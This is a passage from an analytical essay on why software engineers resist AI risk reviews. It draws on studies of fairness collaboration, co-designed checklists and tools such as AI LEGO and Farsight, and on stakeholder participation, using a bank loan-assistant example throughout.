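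That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Its chief privacy officer told staff that automated reviews had proved more accurate and reliable, and the company kept human reviewers for high or novel risks. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta had also laid off 600 people from its AI division that week. An engineer there might have concluded that the company wanted fewer people in general, not only fewer reviewers.

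Automation could make engineers more willing to take part. If software cut the cost of a review from $20,000 to $4,000 and worked just as well, the team in the model would take part, since it expects a review to save it $5,000. If the software caught only half as much, the expected saving would fall to $2,500, less than the cost, and the team would still refuse. Much depends on how well the software sorts cases. For example, a program that checks only for sensitive data would classify the lift-scheduling model in the earlier story as low-risk.

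OpenAI has recently changed who its reviewers work for. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explained that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that apparently nobody lost a job. The arrangement might help reviewers, because working near researchers can let them hear about a design while it is still easy to change. But they may also end up with the same boss as the people whose launch they want to delay.

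Google has moved reviewers both toward and away from the engineers who build its models. In April 2024, it put its responsible AI research teams into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google's *Building for our AI future* said the move was meant "to be closer to where the models are built". In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people was leaving DeepMind for the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. DeepMind's engineers may still be able to consult these reviewers, but the reviewers will no longer report to DeepMind.

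## What engineers doubt about non-engineers' expertise

An engineer with plenty of time and a bonus for taking part might still avoid a risk review because she doubts that a lawyer or a debt adviser can tell her anything useful about a language model. Her objection could run like this:

1. Useful advice about a model's risks requires a technical understanding of the model.
2. Non-developers lack that understanding.
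3. So involving them delays the project without improving any decision.

When researchers ask, most engineers seem to say that non-engineers' expertise matters. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 51 practitioners. Two-thirds rated interdisciplinary collaboration as important or extremely critical for responsible AI, and nobody called it unimportant. Yet about 30% said they never work with non-technical experts, such as ethicists or lawyers, on AI projects, and only about 4% said they always do.

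Doubts about expertise could explain some of that gap, but so could other factors. About half the respondents worked in software development rather than AI, so some may have had no AI project to collaborate on. Others may have taken "interdisciplinary" to mean a data engineer working with a machine learning engineer.

### Questions that need no knowledge of the model

Some review questions are about how the model works, such as how often it makes mistakes and whether more data would help. Others are about who uses the system and what happens to them when it fails. For example, a debt adviser can't explain why a language model invents a $40 fee, but knows what a customer with $40 left until Friday will have to give up to pay it.

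*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) gives examples from interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. One interviewee's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be exploited, assuming that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has a button for leaving quickly, sessions that reset after two hours of inactivity, and no user accounts. Someone who knew how the users live could propose all three features without knowing how a chatbot produces a sentence.

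This kind of knowledge also matters for choices that look purely technical. Trafficking is hard to observe directly, so developers look for measurable proxies, such as certain features of escort advertisements. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite research showing that some of these features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An engineer can measure how reliably a model finds such a feature, but can't tell from that score that the feature often means something else.

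Choosing a fairness measure raises the same problem. Suppose a hospital model flags patients for a scan, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women are ill. In both groups, the model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. It therefore meets a standard called equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. But it flags 24% of the men (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) and 17% of the women (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), so it fails demographic parity, which requires the model to flag equal shares of each group.

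When illness is more common in one group than another, better engineering can't make a useful model have the same error rates in both groups and also flag the same share of each. If the model catches a share *t* of ill patients and wrongly flags a share *f* of healthy ones, it flags *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*) of a group in which a share *p* is ill. When *p* differs between groups, the flagged shares match only if *t* equals *f*, and then the model is no better than chance. An engineer can work this out alone, but a clinician is better placed to judge how a missed illness compares with an unnecessary scan.

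Non-engineers can give useful advice on many questions about harm without technical understanding. They are more likely to need it when estimating how often a failure will happen and when choosing a remedy, because the engineers have to be able to build the remedy.

Domain experts can also be wrong about harm. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees helped develop a screening tool for workers. Frontline practitioners wanted it to collect photographs to tell apart workers with similar names, but the development team left photographs out because it judged them too risky for the workers. This is a developer's account, and nobody can know whether the photographs would have hurt anyone. Still, the developers were more cautious than the practitioners, so a team shouldn't treat an expert's recommendation as final.

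Late reviews can also make outside advice look trivial. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) said that their own or a customer's management had set the system's objective. None described setting it with users or other affected people. Companies seemed to involve outsiders mainly when only small changes were still possible, so engineers would mostly have heard small suggestions from them.

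### What each side misunderstands

Engineers are right that many non-developers misjudge the technology. Deng and colleagues' 2026 review describes workshops where user researchers and product managers tried to plan fairness tests and often underestimated the resources required and the technical limits. Many compliance professionals felt unprepared to turn a governance goal into something a development team could implement. Generative AI has made these problems worse because user researchers and policy officers find it more opaque than older models that sort cases into categories.

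Übellacker (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, reports something similar from interviews with seven people who had led or advised on AI projects in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands. The study covers how organisations adopt AI, not risk review, so it is only indirect evidence here. In one account, managers were very excited about a new system at first, while the people who would have to work with it were more sceptical. The study also describes a psychologist's view of a project as more realistic than a manager's. Engineers who have dealt with an overpromising manager may be too quick to expect a debt adviser to overpromise as well.

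Technical staff have gaps in their own expertise. According to the 2026 review, they often lack training in explaining fairness audit results to designers, managers and compliance staff. They can also misread those results. In a 2020 study the review cites, data scientists relied too much on charts they didn't fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by their models. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then tried to argue that a model was fair using the metrics they had picked. Nobody has given engineers and non-engineers the same test, so it is unclear which side understands the other less.

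The objection also depends on non-developers staying ignorant. One of Übellacker's interviewees had worked with lawyers on the EU's AI Act. The lawyers taught the technical staff about the law and learned from them about ways to reduce risks. Übellacker also concludes from the interviews that people form more realistic expectations of AI by using it and running into its limits. If that is right, the debt adviser might learn more from an afternoon of trying to make the loan assistant fail than from a lecture on language models.

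Rani and colleagues asked four industry experts whether engineers should become competent in ethics as well as technology. The experts thought this desirable but didn't want to require it, and one suggested that engineers learn basic ethical principles and know whom to consult in a dilemma. It seems fair to apply the same standard to how much non-developers need to learn about the technology. The debt adviser should know roughly what the assistant can't do and which engineer to ask about the rest.

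### How practitioners bridge the gap

Somebody still has to do bridging work, which means helping people with different training act on the same problem. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of it and has the same lead author as the 2026 review. The study involved 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers, product managers, engineers and subject matter experts. The researchers interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each. They also held five workshops with 12 people, six of whom they had already interviewed, where participants compared experiences and sketched better ways to collaborate.

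The study relies entirely on self-reports from 23 people who had already worked on fairness, most of them at large technology companies. It is therefore a better source on what willing people try than on how sceptical engineers respond.

Participants said that technical colleagues tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought about customers' concerns but couldn't always turn them into a test. One product manager dealt with this by repurposing some regular team meetings so the whole team could go through the model's false positives and false negatives and discuss what each would mean in the product. For every step in building the model, the product side supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers a guideline for implementing it.

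At another such session, a designer drew diagrams of how colleagues' different ways of evaluating the system were connected as they talked. The designer said people began to use similar terms and collaborate once they understood each other's goals.

Some practitioners began by discussing what "fair" meant for their product. One designer ran workshops with colleagues on what would make a product recommendation fair, using methods designers use with clients. Another brought a deck of cards with a hundred questions about values and ethics, because people new to the subject didn't know what to discuss. Three participants organised company-wide hackathons, a format engineers already knew and liked.

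Some people also did this bridging through documents. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that used situations from their own service to explain measures such as equalised odds. A product manager added examples to the company's fairness guidelines to show what each one meant for a product that detects sentiment in text. A designer wrote a document describing who used a system directly and who might be affected without using it, and shared it with several AI teams.

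In the workshops, two data scientists called that designer's materials extremely valuable. Their approval is slightly better evidence than the designer's own opinion, because the materials were meant for colleagues like them. But they too had volunteered for a study of fairness work, and nobody checked whether the materials had led to changes in a model.

### Piggybacking on privacy reviews and scores

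When an organisation gave fairness work little support, some participants attached it to something the organisation already supported. Deng and colleagues call this piggybacking.

One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt it. The company did take privacy seriously, and it required every product team to answer ten questions in a privacy impact assessment before a launch. A teammate suggested adding fairness questions to that form. The data scientist no longer had to persuade anybody to fill in a new form, and later heard from people in other teams who wanted to work on fairness.

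This put the questions to every team, though teams could still have answered them as a formality. The people who came forward are better evidence of buy-in. The data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last and wanted leaders to fund fairness work separately. Everyone who reported using privacy procedures in this way worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a startup may have no such procedures to reuse.

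Others appealed to engineers' liking for numbers. One product manager rated models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those without a fairness analysis or an explanation of their behaviour. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. Another used a toolkit to calculate disparities between demographic groups, and found that this made it easier to explain to data scientists why the work mattered.

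Engineers might pay attention to these numbers, but the numbers can also misrepresent the harm. The product manager who calculated disparities admitted that the figures were often inaccurate proxies for harm and left out much of the detail. The bank's assistant could score 10 out of 10 on a test for offensive replies and still give polite, wrong answers about missed payments.

### Who does the extra work

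Bridging work mostly fell to the few people who cared about it, and in most of the organisations it wasn't reflected in annual evaluations. A machine learning engineer at a small consultancy kept getting the same questions from colleagues, so she wrote a crash course on fairness in her spare time. The company later made it standard reading for new employees. She sometimes made several major revisions in a week to keep it up to date, but her leaders usually overlooked the effort.

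The same engineer felt uncomfortable, as a woman of colour, lecturing everyone on why fairness should come first. A research scientist said engineers and data scientists walked out of meetings, leaving the scientist to turn the discussion into principles the team could use. When a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't got the answer last time.

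Several of these bridge-builders were engineers or data scientists themselves, so the problem is more than non-engineers wanting patience from engineers. Colleagues don't see the evenings one person spends translating to keep a review running smoothly, so if she stops and meetings become confused, they may blame the non-developers' lack of expertise.

Deng and colleagues suggest that companies count this work in performance reviews and create formal roles for it. That would at least make the burden visible, but the study has no evidence on whether it would make other engineers more willing to take part.

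### The handoff problem and AI LEGO

Non-developers can't give good advice on decisions they never hear about. Engineers often decide early what data to train on, what the model should predict and how to measure success, but don't explain these choices in a form that a designer or product manager can assess. *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the knowledge handoff challenge.

They began with hour-long sessions with four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought someone with strong technical skills should start the development plan, to keep it feasible. One complained, "My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve." But three acknowledged it was hard to translate technical specifications into choices that others could evaluate. General tools such as Google Docs and the task tracker Jira didn't help much with this.

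The researchers then built AI LEGO, a web tool that divides the work into steps:

1. The developer lays out a plan as a chain of blocks. The blocks cover eight stages of development, from formulating the problem to collecting feedback, and each comes with a prompt. For the dataset, the developer describes where the training data comes from and how the team prepares it.
2. A product manager or designer opens each block and sees a question about possible harm. For testing, one question is whether the performance measures are enough to judge success. The reviewer's concerns stay attached to the block.
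3. The reviewer describes people whom the system might affect, and a language model (GPT-4 in the study) simulates how they might react to the plan. The reviewer decides which of these reactions point to a real harm.

The developer can then revise the plan.

Wu and colleagues tested the tool with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. Every developer wrote three plans for systems adapted from real AI incidents. The product manager and designer then reviewed the plans separately, with about 15 minutes for each. They reviewed one plan in Google Docs with a standard table for listing harms, one in a version of AI LEGO without the simulated people, and one in the full version. The order varied between teams.

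With the full version, reviewers found an average of 5.6 harms per plan, compared with 1.9 with Google Docs. Two of the researchers rated each harm without knowing which tool the reviewer had used. They judged the harms found with the full version 15% more likely to occur, but found no significant difference in severity. These ratings are a weak point of the study because the two raters initially agreed only moderately on likelihood and even less on severity, and settled their differences by discussion.

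This is better evidence than an interview, because the same people worked with and without the tool. It also counts against the objection, because product managers and designers, often without advanced technical skills, found plausible harms in a technical plan once they had a plain-language version and some help thinking it through. But the help may have mattered more than the plan. Eight of the 12 reviewers mainly credited the simulated people, so part of the gain could come from a language model's brainstorming rather than a better handoff.

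The experiment also didn't measure whether developers accepted the concerns or changed their designs, which is where engineers' cooperation matters most. The teammates were strangers who each worked alone with a researcher, and the plans went through a single round of review. An engineer who worries about delay might even see 5.6 harms instead of 1.9 as a drawback, since each one needs an answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that getting knowledge from non-technical staff back to technical staff still needs study, and they don't regard simulated people as a substitute for real ones.

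### What the debt adviser can and cannot contribute

The bank's engineers could try a handoff with just a page of plain text. In it, they might explain to the debt adviser that the assistant answers from the bank's help pages and has access only to the current conversation, and that they had tested it on last year's customer emails.

The adviser doesn't need to understand language models to find problems with this. People in serious arrears often stop writing to the bank, so the emails would leave out many of the customers most at risk. The assistant also has no memory, so it can't notice that a customer is asking to move a payment date for the third time in two months. Finding this second problem took both the engineers' knowledge of the assistant's memory and the adviser's knowledge that repeated requests are a warning sign.

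The adviser's experience is also biased, because people usually go to a debt charity after something has gone wrong. That may be why the adviser wanted a human to handle every customer who mentions a missed payment, even those who only need to register a new bank card.

Suppose the adviser reads the engineers' 200 trial conversations and marks 30 in which the customer seems to be struggling. The engineers then test their narrower trigger, which passes 50 conversations to a human, including 24 of the 30. It needs a quarter of the staff time but misses the other six. The engineers could hardly have run this test without the adviser's marks, and the adviser couldn't have guessed the result. The adviser can explain what may happen to the six customers, and the engineers can say whether a different trigger would catch them. Neither side's expertise settles how many staff to pay for, which is the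 bank's decision.

Even this modest arrangement takes organising. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues cites two studies in which companies tried and failed to bring in domain experts to evaluate models, because schedules didn't match and the budget was too small. Developers in healthcare also struggled to share data with clinicians because of privacy rules. The bank would probably have to remove names and account details from the conversations before anyone at the charity could read them. If that takes ten hours and writing the page takes three, the product manager should put 13 hours in the project plan and assign the work to someone. Otherwise it will probably fall to whichever engineer already cares most about the review.

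## Participation in designing the review and the system

The bank's engineers had no part in writing the review form they have to complete, scheduling the joint sessions or deciding that a debt adviser would attend. An engineer who finds the form badly timed, or full of questions that make little sense for a language model, may resist the review without objecting to the adviser. An obvious remedy is to let engineers help design the procedure.

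People often use "participation" both for engineers helping to design the review and for outsiders helping to design the AI system, as when the debt adviser helps design the loan assistant. These two kinds of participation can work against each other. Involving engineers in designing the review is meant to make it easier for them to use and encourage them to take it more seriously. Outsiders' involvement is meant to make the system serve people better, but it usually gives the engineers more work, including extra sessions, objections to answer and sometimes a design to redo. If engineers could change the review form however they liked, they might well start by cutting the session with the adviser.

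### A checklist designed with 48 practitioners

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies on a checklist for making AI systems fairer. Eighteen were software engineers, data scientists or machine learning engineers, and 15 were product or programme managers.

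The researchers involved future users because checklists designed without users had failed in other fields. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote cockpit checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought other checks made them redundant, and so missed critical actions. Surgeons at first refused to use surgical checklists.

The researchers held 14 interviews while drafting a checklist based on existing checklists. Then 38 people went through the draft in two rounds of 90-minute workshops. They stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on those their team would find especially easy or hard. Between rounds, the researchers revised the checklist and drew storyboards of teams using it well or badly, which participants in the second round criticised.

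The most practical result was a set of "pause points", a term from medicine. Participants named moments when their teams already stopped to take stock, and the researchers suggested working through the matching parts of the checklist then. Participants also wanted to adapt the checklist to their own products, so the researchers offered it as a starting point. Some participants worried that teams would game any numerical threshold. The checklist has none, and teams define their own fairness criteria. This won't please every engineer, since those Ali and colleagues heard about wanted to know exactly what score they had to reach.

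Co-design did not remove the part of the review that engineers thought hardest. Most participants thought it would be difficult to collect the views of diverse stakeholders, because they lacked the resources or the research methods. The researchers still put a request for these views into every stage of the checklist, hoping it would help teams push for change. This was reasonable, since a checklist containing only what engineers find convenient would leave out much of what a review is for.

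The process took little of the participants' time. Forty workshop places at 90 minutes each come to 60 hours, and the interviews add 14 to 21. The total, which excludes the researchers' own work, is close to the 80 hours that the bank's ten people would spend in meetings for a single review.

Most participants liked the idea of a fairness checklist. One said that people in an engineering company will optimise for whatever process exists. However, participants gave these opinions before anyone had used the checklist on a real project. The researchers planned to try it with teams afterwards.

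### What teams have to do to use the checklist

*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a 2024 follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, provides some evidence of later use. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, and three of the practitioners had already used the 2020 checklist. In sessions of about an hour, each participant adapted the checklist to their own product while thinking aloud, and sketched how their team had adapted it or would adapt it.

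Adapting the checklist took work of its own. Somebody has to decide which items apply, add rules specific to the field (such as those on patient data), fit everything into the team's planning software, and turn broad questions into tasks. A participant who worked on policy loved the question about whom a system gives power to or takes power from, but expected any colleague who received it to ask what to do about it. At the bank, the question might become a test of whether customers can still reach a person after the assistant turns down a payment holiday. Writing that test takes some thought and some knowledge of borrowers.

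Participants mostly expected a product manager to do this work with help from data scientists. They were much less sure who should decide whether a team had completed an item properly. A product manager who had used the checklist wanted a trained adviser with the authority to check. Another participant called responsibility for the template "a gray zone" and said the template might never improve without an owner.

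Participants also saw benefits. A manager at a data science consultancy, who had used a different ethics checklist, described going through it with clients at the start of a project. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the manager could point back to that conversation. Other participants expected that adapting the checklist together would make their colleagues more aware of fairness, but the manager's account is more convincing because it describes something the manager had already done.

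Letting teams adapt a checklist also lets them remove whatever is inconvenient. One of the three who had used the 2020 checklist asked if teams could bypass stages that weren't relevant to them. Sometimes they should, but a team can be wrong about what is relevant. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that modified a documentation template and reused it for a dataset it thought was similar, but the modified version lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the new data. The bank's team could make the same mistake if it dropped questions about payments because its assistant only gives information, then reused the shortened checklist for an assistant that can move money.

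The follow-up shows that at least three people used the checklist, but not how many others tried it, gave it up or never opened it. It also relies on what people remembered or chose to mention. All 13 participants had experience of fairness work, so they were probably more willing than most to put in the effort. The consultancy manager admitted to not knowing how to get companies to engage in good faith, which is close to the problem of buy-in.

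### A report template and a tool for writing prompts

Other co-design projects have produced different aids, with similar gaps in the evidence. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, developed a template based on the EU's AI Act, a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, and an international standard for managing AI systems. Two compliance experts helped with the first version. Over the next four versions, 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts commented in individual half-hour sessions. The practitioners came from a large technology company. Most were researchers, and only one or two were engineers.

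Their comments changed how the template sorts risks. The regulations refer to harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society, but practitioners found it hard to imagine realistic risks under those headings. The researchers instead grouped risks by where they come from: the system's technical parts, people's interactions with it, or its wider effects on society. An engineer can begin with the familiar technical parts and work outward. The researchers also divided the template into sections that teams could rearrange or leave out.

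For the evaluation, eight practitioners and five compliance experts read a finished report on a meeting app in the new format, along with a simpler one modelled on existing templates. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope. They found both formats easy to complete, but they only read the reports. Two people who had worked on the app supplied the information by responding to 32 statements, and two of the researchers arranged their answers into the template. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how an engineer would feel about filling in the template before a deadline.

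Bogucka and colleagues describe the evaluators as new to the project, but their table lists eight practitioners whose ages, degrees and specialities almost exactly match those of the first eight co-designers. This could be a mistake in the table. If it isn't, more than half the evaluators rated a template they had helped to design.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) co-designed Farsight, a tool for people who build applications by writing instructions (prompts) for a language model. It displays an alert beside the prompt, news stories about related AI failures, and possible uses and harms suggested by a language model. Users can open and edit a diagram that links each use to the people it affects and the harms they might suffer.

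Ten Google employees, six of them software engineers, helped design the tool. Each brought a recent prompt, tried early prototypes and rated 15 ideas from 1 to 5. They liked being able to edit the suggested uses and to export the harms (both 4.2). They disliked an animated assistant like Microsoft's old Clippy (2.8) and a feed of the latest AI incidents (2.4). The finished tool has no such assistant and shows related incidents by default. The researchers also adopted suggestions to sort harms into categories and let users rate their severity, but they did not build a proposed system of game-like rewards.

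One reluctant engineer seems to have been especially useful. None of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms when writing prompts, and this engineer said they avoided compliance tools "unless I have to". The researchers decided to put Farsight inside the software where people already write prompts, so that nobody would have to start a separate procedure. If they had consulted only enthusiasts, they might not have heard about this reluctance.

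Wang and colleagues then tested the tool with 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant listed possible harms from an email summariser, used one of three aids to examine a second system, and then listed harms from an article summariser without help. The researchers assigned 14 people to the full version of Farsight, 14 to a simpler version and 14 to a written guide. They did this at random, subject to how long each person could stay.

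People who had used the full version found an average of 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first. Those who had used the simpler version found 3 more, while the group with the written guide found slightly fewer. The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change significantly in any group, but the raters agreed with one another only slightly, which weakens this evidence.

This experiment gives fairly good evidence that Farsight helps people think of more harms, at least for the rest of the session. Each session lasted 60 or 90 minutes, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would use the tool again a month later. It also couldn't show whether co-design caused the improvement, because the written guide differed from Farsight in many ways. For example, the guide had no language model to suggest harms, and Wu and colleagues' test of AI LEGO suggests that such help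 may matter a great deal.

### Does taking part make engineers use a review?

Supporters of co-design might argue as follows:

1. Engineers who help design a review get one that suits their work, and feel that it is partly theirs.
2. People are more likely to use a procedure that suits them and that they feel is theirs.
3. So co-design makes engineers more likely to adopt the review.

The argument for participation combines two effects that would reach different people. A form that fits the work better helps everyone who later has to complete it. A feeling of ownership can affect only those who helped design the form, perhaps 20 people in a company with thousands of engineers, because the rest will see it as like any other form from head office.

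If ownership matters most, each team should adapt the review for itself, as participants in the 2024 follow-up did, though this takes some of every team's time. If fit matters most, the company can co-design the form once. Suppose this takes 80 hours of staff time and saves each member of the bank's seven-person development team one hour per review. Similar teams would recover those 80 hours after 12 reviews, even if nobody felt any ownership.

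None of the three projects compared a co-designed procedure with an otherwise similar one that engineers did not help design. The closest quantitative evidence comes from surgery. Madaio and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review by Borchard and colleagues, which found that staff used surgical checklists more, and that the checklists worked better, when hospitals involved staff in designing and introducing them.

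This supports co-design, although hospitals that involve their staff may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Only some of the evidence carries over to AI. A surgical team performs the same checks in every operation, such as confirming the patient's identity, and an observer can see whether it has done them. Many questions in an AI review have no agreed answer, so a team can respond to all of them without thinking hard about any. Involving teams in the design might therefore raise the number of completed forms but do little for buy-in. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better comparison for AI, because its checklists make sure that people have met and discussed risks that nobody could list in advance. There is little research on how well such checklists work.

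Another problem is that the participants were volunteers. All three projects recruited through mailing lists or personal contacts, and the template project looked for people who knew the AI Act. Someone who volunteers to improve a fairness checklist may have been willing to use one anyway.

Comparing engineers who volunteer for co-design with those who don't can greatly overstate its effect, as an invented example shows. A company has 100 engineers, and 20 volunteer to co-design its review. A year later, 16 of the 20 volunteers (80%) take reviews seriously, compared with 24 of the other 80 engineers (30%). If 15 of the volunteers would have taken reviews seriously anyway, co-design won over only one engineer.

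A company could learn more by choosing participants by lot. If 40 engineers volunteer for 20 places, the 20 who miss out make a fair comparison group, and any later difference between the two groups is probably due to taking part. To test the form itself, the company could give the co-designed version to half of its other teams and the old version to the rest. In both cases it should count signs that engineers accept the review, such as reasoned replies to the debt adviser's concerns, as well as completed forms.

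Even without such a test, it seems sensible to ask engineers about timing, wording, examples and software. They know when a question comes too late to be useful, and fixing that takes little effort. They should have less say over which harms the review covers, because they have an interest in leaving out those that are awkward for them. To address this, Bogucka and colleagues included compliance experts, who checked whether anything required by the regulations was missing. At the bank, the engineers might move the adviser's session to a quieter week, but they shouldn't be able to cancel it.

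### Why and how companies involve outsiders

Companies have consulted one group of stakeholders, their customers, about software for decades. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues finds that AI practitioners are beginning to engage with data annotators, end users and domain experts, often with friction. Companies and advocates of responsible AI do not always want the same things from these people.

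*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* shows this difference. The researchers read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including governments, the OECD and campaign groups. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to give affected people more power over decisions. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, mostly about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them.

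The practitioners involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons. In the survey, 58% said they did so to understand stakeholders' needs, 48% to make the system easier to use and 41% to fit customers' expectations. Legal compliance was a less common reason (28%), but those who chose it tended to rank it highly. Only 11% involved stakeholders to give affected people a say.

The choice of whom to involve followed the same pattern. Typical users took part in 58% of cases and domain experts in 23%. Although 32% of respondents said their system affected people who didn't use it, only 11% involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved them. At the bank, a customer's husband might share the debt without using the app. A wrong answer about a payment holiday could hurt him as much as his wife, but user testing wouldn't include him.

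The study did not find that respondents were significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. However, only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public, and with so few cases a statistical test could easily miss a real difference.

Engineers often have a say in who participates. When asked who decides which stakeholders to involve, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named someone responsible for ethics, and 9% a user experience researcher. Engineers who doubt that a debt adviser has anything to teach them may simply not invite one, and the company would then not see their resistance.

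The survey also fits what interviewees said about outsiders joining after management has set the objective. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). Three interviewees did use outside views to check whether an objective set by management was worth pursuing, so earlier involvement is possible.

### When findings are unwelcome

Involving outsiders doesn't mean that anyone will act on what they say. Eight of the ten interviewees in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the organisation's commercial interests. Seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. Nearly half said the main difficulty was persuading others to accept the findings.

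One interviewee had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group. The interviewee said that management cared only about damage to the company's reputation and would do "a bit" if bad press threatened its figures. The interviewee also felt pressure to come back with the answers managers wanted. This is one account from someone unhappy with the response, but it describes a particular event and fits what the other interviewees reported.

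Almost all the interviewees saw themselves as mediators who tried to defend stakeholders' interests within the limits set by their employer. Sometimes, then, the people building the system agree with the outsider, and the objection comes from management. A workshop to improve engineers' attitudes would not help such a team. But nobody interviewed the managers, and the interviewees may have overstated their role as mediators because people like to see themselves as reasonable.

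The study probably overstates how often AI teams involve stakeholders. The researchers advertised it as being about stakeholder involvement, which would have attracted people who care about the subject. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related skills and screening questions. Most participants were men based in the UK. For these reasons, the percentages should not be treated as precise. But if people interested in the subject rarely involve the public, other teams are unlikely to do it more often.

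### Consultation without a share in decisions

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term "participation-washing" for involvement that makes a company look open without changing much. The paper distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. The debt adviser's participation is work if they mark 200 conversations for the bank, and consultation if the bank asks for their opinion and then decides by itself. Participation as justice would have to be genuine and long-term, which might mean giving borrowers a continuing say in what the assistant is allowed to do.

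An older example shows why better products aren't enough to answer the criticism. Large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s while developing office technology. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), they involved future users to raise quality and save time and money. Consumers got some benefit from the improvements, but the people who helped with the design did not necessarily gain anything and were very unlikely to gain power.

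This criticism is persuasive about who holds power, but consultation can still be useful. If the bank improves the assistant because the adviser warned it about payment dates, borrowers are better off even though the bank made the decision alone. Consultation becomes a pretence when the company has already made up its mind, or when it later cites the meeting as proof that borrowers approved. The adviser is an expert on debt, but borrowers didn't choose the adviser to represent them, so the adviser can't give approval on their behalf.

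Sham consultation may also make engineers less cooperative. A team that has seen management ignore the adviser twice has good reason to consider a third session a waste of time. Engineers who are asked to "co-design" a form that the company's lawyers have already approved may feel the same way, and end up more cynical than if nobody had asked them. These effects are plausible, but the studies of co-design and stakeholder involvement described above did not measure them.

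Before each session, the product manager could write down which decisions are still open and who will make them. For example, the bank might still be willing to change the rules for when the assistant hands a customer to a human, but not which supplier it uses. The adviser could then decide whether the session is worth attending, and the engineers would know which suggestions they might have to act on. If only minor decisions are still open, such as the colour of the buttons, the bank has invited the adviser too late.

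Outsiders can have more influence without the control over launches that some review boards have. The bank could promise a written reason for every recommendation it rejects, or let the adviser take a disagreement to a senior manager. It could also agree that the assistant won't discuss repossession unless the adviser approves the wording. Each step gives the adviser more power and the engineers more work. A bank that wants affected people to share in decisions should expect some more resistance, and shouldn't tell engineers that the arrangement will save time.

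The company should also pay outsiders for their help. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* argues that companies should recognise participation in design as work. Reading 200 conversations at three minutes each takes ten hours, and if the bank doesn't pay for that time, a debt charity is subsidising the bank. The paper also proposes a database of failed attempts at participation in different sectors, so that others can learn from them. This would be valuable because a company that invites outsiders, ignores them and quietly drops the idea has little reason to publish what happened.

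## First contact with review through training, stories and champions

The bank's engineers may make up their minds about the risk review before they meet the debt adviser. Their first contact with it could be an online course, a form attached to an email or a colleague who is keen on AI ethics. A bad first experience makes the later review harder. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops at Google in which some participants saw ethics as an obstacle to their work. According to the facilitators, these people had often just been through mandatory ethics training or an ethics review, and had found it disappointing or its recommendations impossible to apply.

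This is only the facilitators' impression, but it suggests that a company should judge a team's first contact with the review by whether engineers are more willing to take part afterwards. The most careful test of such a first contact so far used short stories.

### Stories about a developer's own system

Nahar and colleagues found in their 2023 fieldwork that coaching and templates had little effect on the data scientists, so they looked for something that would get developers' attention. They drew on a theory of adult learning in which people rethink their assumptions when a contradictory experience makes them uncomfortable, and proposed showing developers a fictional story in which the developers' own system hurts someone. Each story should be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant to the system, and the set should cover a range of people and harms. The researchers call these "sticky"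 stories, after a book on marketing.

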